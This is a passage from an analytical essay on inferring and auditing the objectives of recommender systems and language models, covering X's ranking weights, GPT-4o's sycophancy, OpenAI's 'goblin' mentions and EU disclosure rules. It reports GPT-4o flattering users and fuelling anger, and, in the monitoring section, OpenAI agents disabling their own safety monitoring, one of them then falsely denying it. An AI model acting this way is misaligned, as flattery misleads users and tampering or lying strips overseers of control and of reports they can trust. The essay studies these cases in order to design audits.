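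Bier also said that X had since given replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" and cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code adds 15 points to a base of 5, which multiplies the weight by four, not 15, so even a well-informed insider's description of a reward is worth checking against the reward itself.

X's published weights leave a lot out. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that any political bias is now in the trained model and no longer in readable code. If the model predicts that insulting posts will get many replies, the formula adds points to those posts even though it doesn't mention insults. Readers on Slashdot asked how anyone could know that X runs the published code, and Mick found that at least one switch was missing from the published code.

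### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them absurdly. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The obvious inference was that OpenAI had trained it on users' approval. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and the next day, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

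OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

So the guess about users' approval was largely right. But something in the primary signal did restrain flattery until the update made that restraint too weak, so it would have been wrong to infer that the reward had no penalty for flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal deducts 1 point for a flattering answer and user feedback adds 2. If feedback makes up 20 percent of the total reward, a flattering answer loses 0.4 points overall. If feedback makes up 40 percent, the same answer gains 0.2 points, even though the primary signal still deducts 1 point for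 it.

An outsider with both versions of the model could have estimated that change from −0.4 to +0.2, up to the unknown scale. The models' answers wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI had added a bonus, cut a penalty or given the old penalty a smaller share, and each of these needs a different repair.

Inferring the company's priorities from the model's flattery would have been harder still. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its required pre-release tests did not include one for it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. The company launched anyway because its formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI later called this decision wrong, but the decision is weak evidence that the company was indifferent to flattery, since the testers had mostly objected to changes in tone and style.

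OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and published no weights. The account doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have directly shown how much that signal mattered. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Why the models mentioned goblins

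OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In April 2026, outsiders noticed a line in the instructions for Codex, the company's coding tool, that was meant to suppress mentions of such creatures. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that the researcher Ethan Mollick correctly guessed from this line that the model must otherwise mention goblins a lot.

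The cause was much harder to see from outside. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response, on average, as the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

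OpenAI applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. This would badly mislead an auditor who relied on the log-ratio formula. If mentions of a rare word triple in both settings, the formula gives a bonus of about 1.1β in both, including the one where OpenAI never applied the reward.

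According to OpenAI, the style transferred from one setting to the other, then spread further when some answers from reinforcement learning went into the examples that later models learned to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As with the training effects described earlier, the behaviour had spread beyond the setting where it was first rewarded.

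An outsider could have partly diagnosed the fault by asking ChatGPT the same questions under each personality. Giving the Nerdy instructions to an older model would then have helped separate the effect of the instructions from that of training. But identifying which reward was responsible required the training logs and the reward scores. The case is an encouraging example of an audit, but it doesn't test whether an audit can find missing penalties, because the fault was an unintended bonus for something mostly harmless.

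### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

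The training reward may have had no penalty for tampering with monitors, but there are other possible explanations. The reward could have penalized tampering, and the agents could have misread their instructions so that this didn't seem to count as tampering. Or the situation may never have come up in training, in which case even a large penalty would have taught them nothing about it. OpenAI could inspect its own reward functions and still had no satisfying answer, so nobody can yet check an outsider's guess.

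More tests could rule out some explanations. OpenAI describes the same problem in its research on whether models seek reward. If researchers teach a model that its grader prefers one style of code and the model adopts that style, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also assume that the user wants that style, or training may merely have brought the style to mind. The researchers therefore test the model where the grader's preference conflicts with that of another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, and observe which preference it follows.

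A similar test would work for the monitoring cases. An auditor could repeat the task with an explicit order to leave the monitor alone, and again with a monitor that doesn't slow the work. An agent that stops interfering with the monitor after the explicit order had probably misread its instructions. An agent that ignores the order only when the monitor slows it down is giving up monitoring to make progress on the task, and the auditor can then measure how much progress is enough to make it do so.

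### What the law requires companies to state

The European Union already requires companies to disclose some information about their systems' objectives. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include at least the most significant criteria that determine what a user sees and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters", but it doesn't have to include numerical weights. Under Article 40, the largest platforms must also explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms to regulators on request.

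Meta's public descriptions of its ranking systems are an example of what companies disclose. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists significant predictions, such as how long someone will spend looking at a post, and the signals behind them. *Facebook Feed AI system* warns that the models and signals change frequently. In 2018, a list like this could have included "how likely you are to react to a post" without hinting that an angry reaction counted as much as five likes.

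The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4o to keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for" (Article 53 and Annex XI). Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. Some open-source models are exempt.

A system's "objective" can mean either what its developer intended or the reward it was trained on. In April 2025, OpenAI could have truthfully said that it designed GPT-4o to be helpful and honest, or that it trained the model on a mixture of signals that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Only the second description would have helped anyone predict that the model would flatter users. The EU's AI Office should therefore ask developers for the reward signals and their weights.

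### Checking a statement against behaviour

Testing a company's statement is easier than inferring an objective from nothing, because the statement rules out some behaviour in advance. Suppose a platform states that it counts a predicted complaint at least 50 times as heavily as a predicted like. An auditor finds two posts that differ only in these predictions:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a complaint |
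|---|---|---|
| Post A | 6% | 0.2% |
| Post B | 4% | 0.1% |

Under the stated rule, post A gains 0.02 from likes relative to B and loses at least 0.05 from complaints, so B should rank higher. If the platform puts A first, a complaint counts for at most 20 likes, and the statement is false for that pair. The auditor doesn't need to know the other weights if the other predictions are equal.

The platform would have to supply its predictions, because outsiders see only which posts appear. With a browser extension like the one Epstein and colleagues used, an auditor can at least compare the feed with the posts available from the accounts a user follows. To test whether complaints have any effect, the auditor could run pairs of accounts that behave identically except that one keeps pressing "not interested".

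Apparent violations often have innocent causes. On X, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75 percent of its score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent. Safety filters remove some posts, and the system moves others to keep advertisements away from unsuitable content. A user who refreshes within three minutes may get scores from the previous request. The auditor should therefore compare original posts by different followed authors within a single fresh feed, use the weights in force that day, and look for a pattern of violations.

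X has made part of this possible by letting outsiders run its ranker. Someone could feed it the posts from a volunteer's account and compare its ranking with the order the volunteer saw. Persistent differences that the known filters can't explain would suggest that X is running something other than the published code.

The auditor can compare versions of a language model. If a company states that its reward penalizes flattery, flattery should not become more common during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o would have failed that test before its release. A failure wouldn't prove the statement false, because mentions of goblins also became more common in a setting where OpenAI had not applied the reward that favoured them. But it would justify asking for the reward scores of logged answers with and without flattery, the same comparison OpenAI ran for mentions of goblins.
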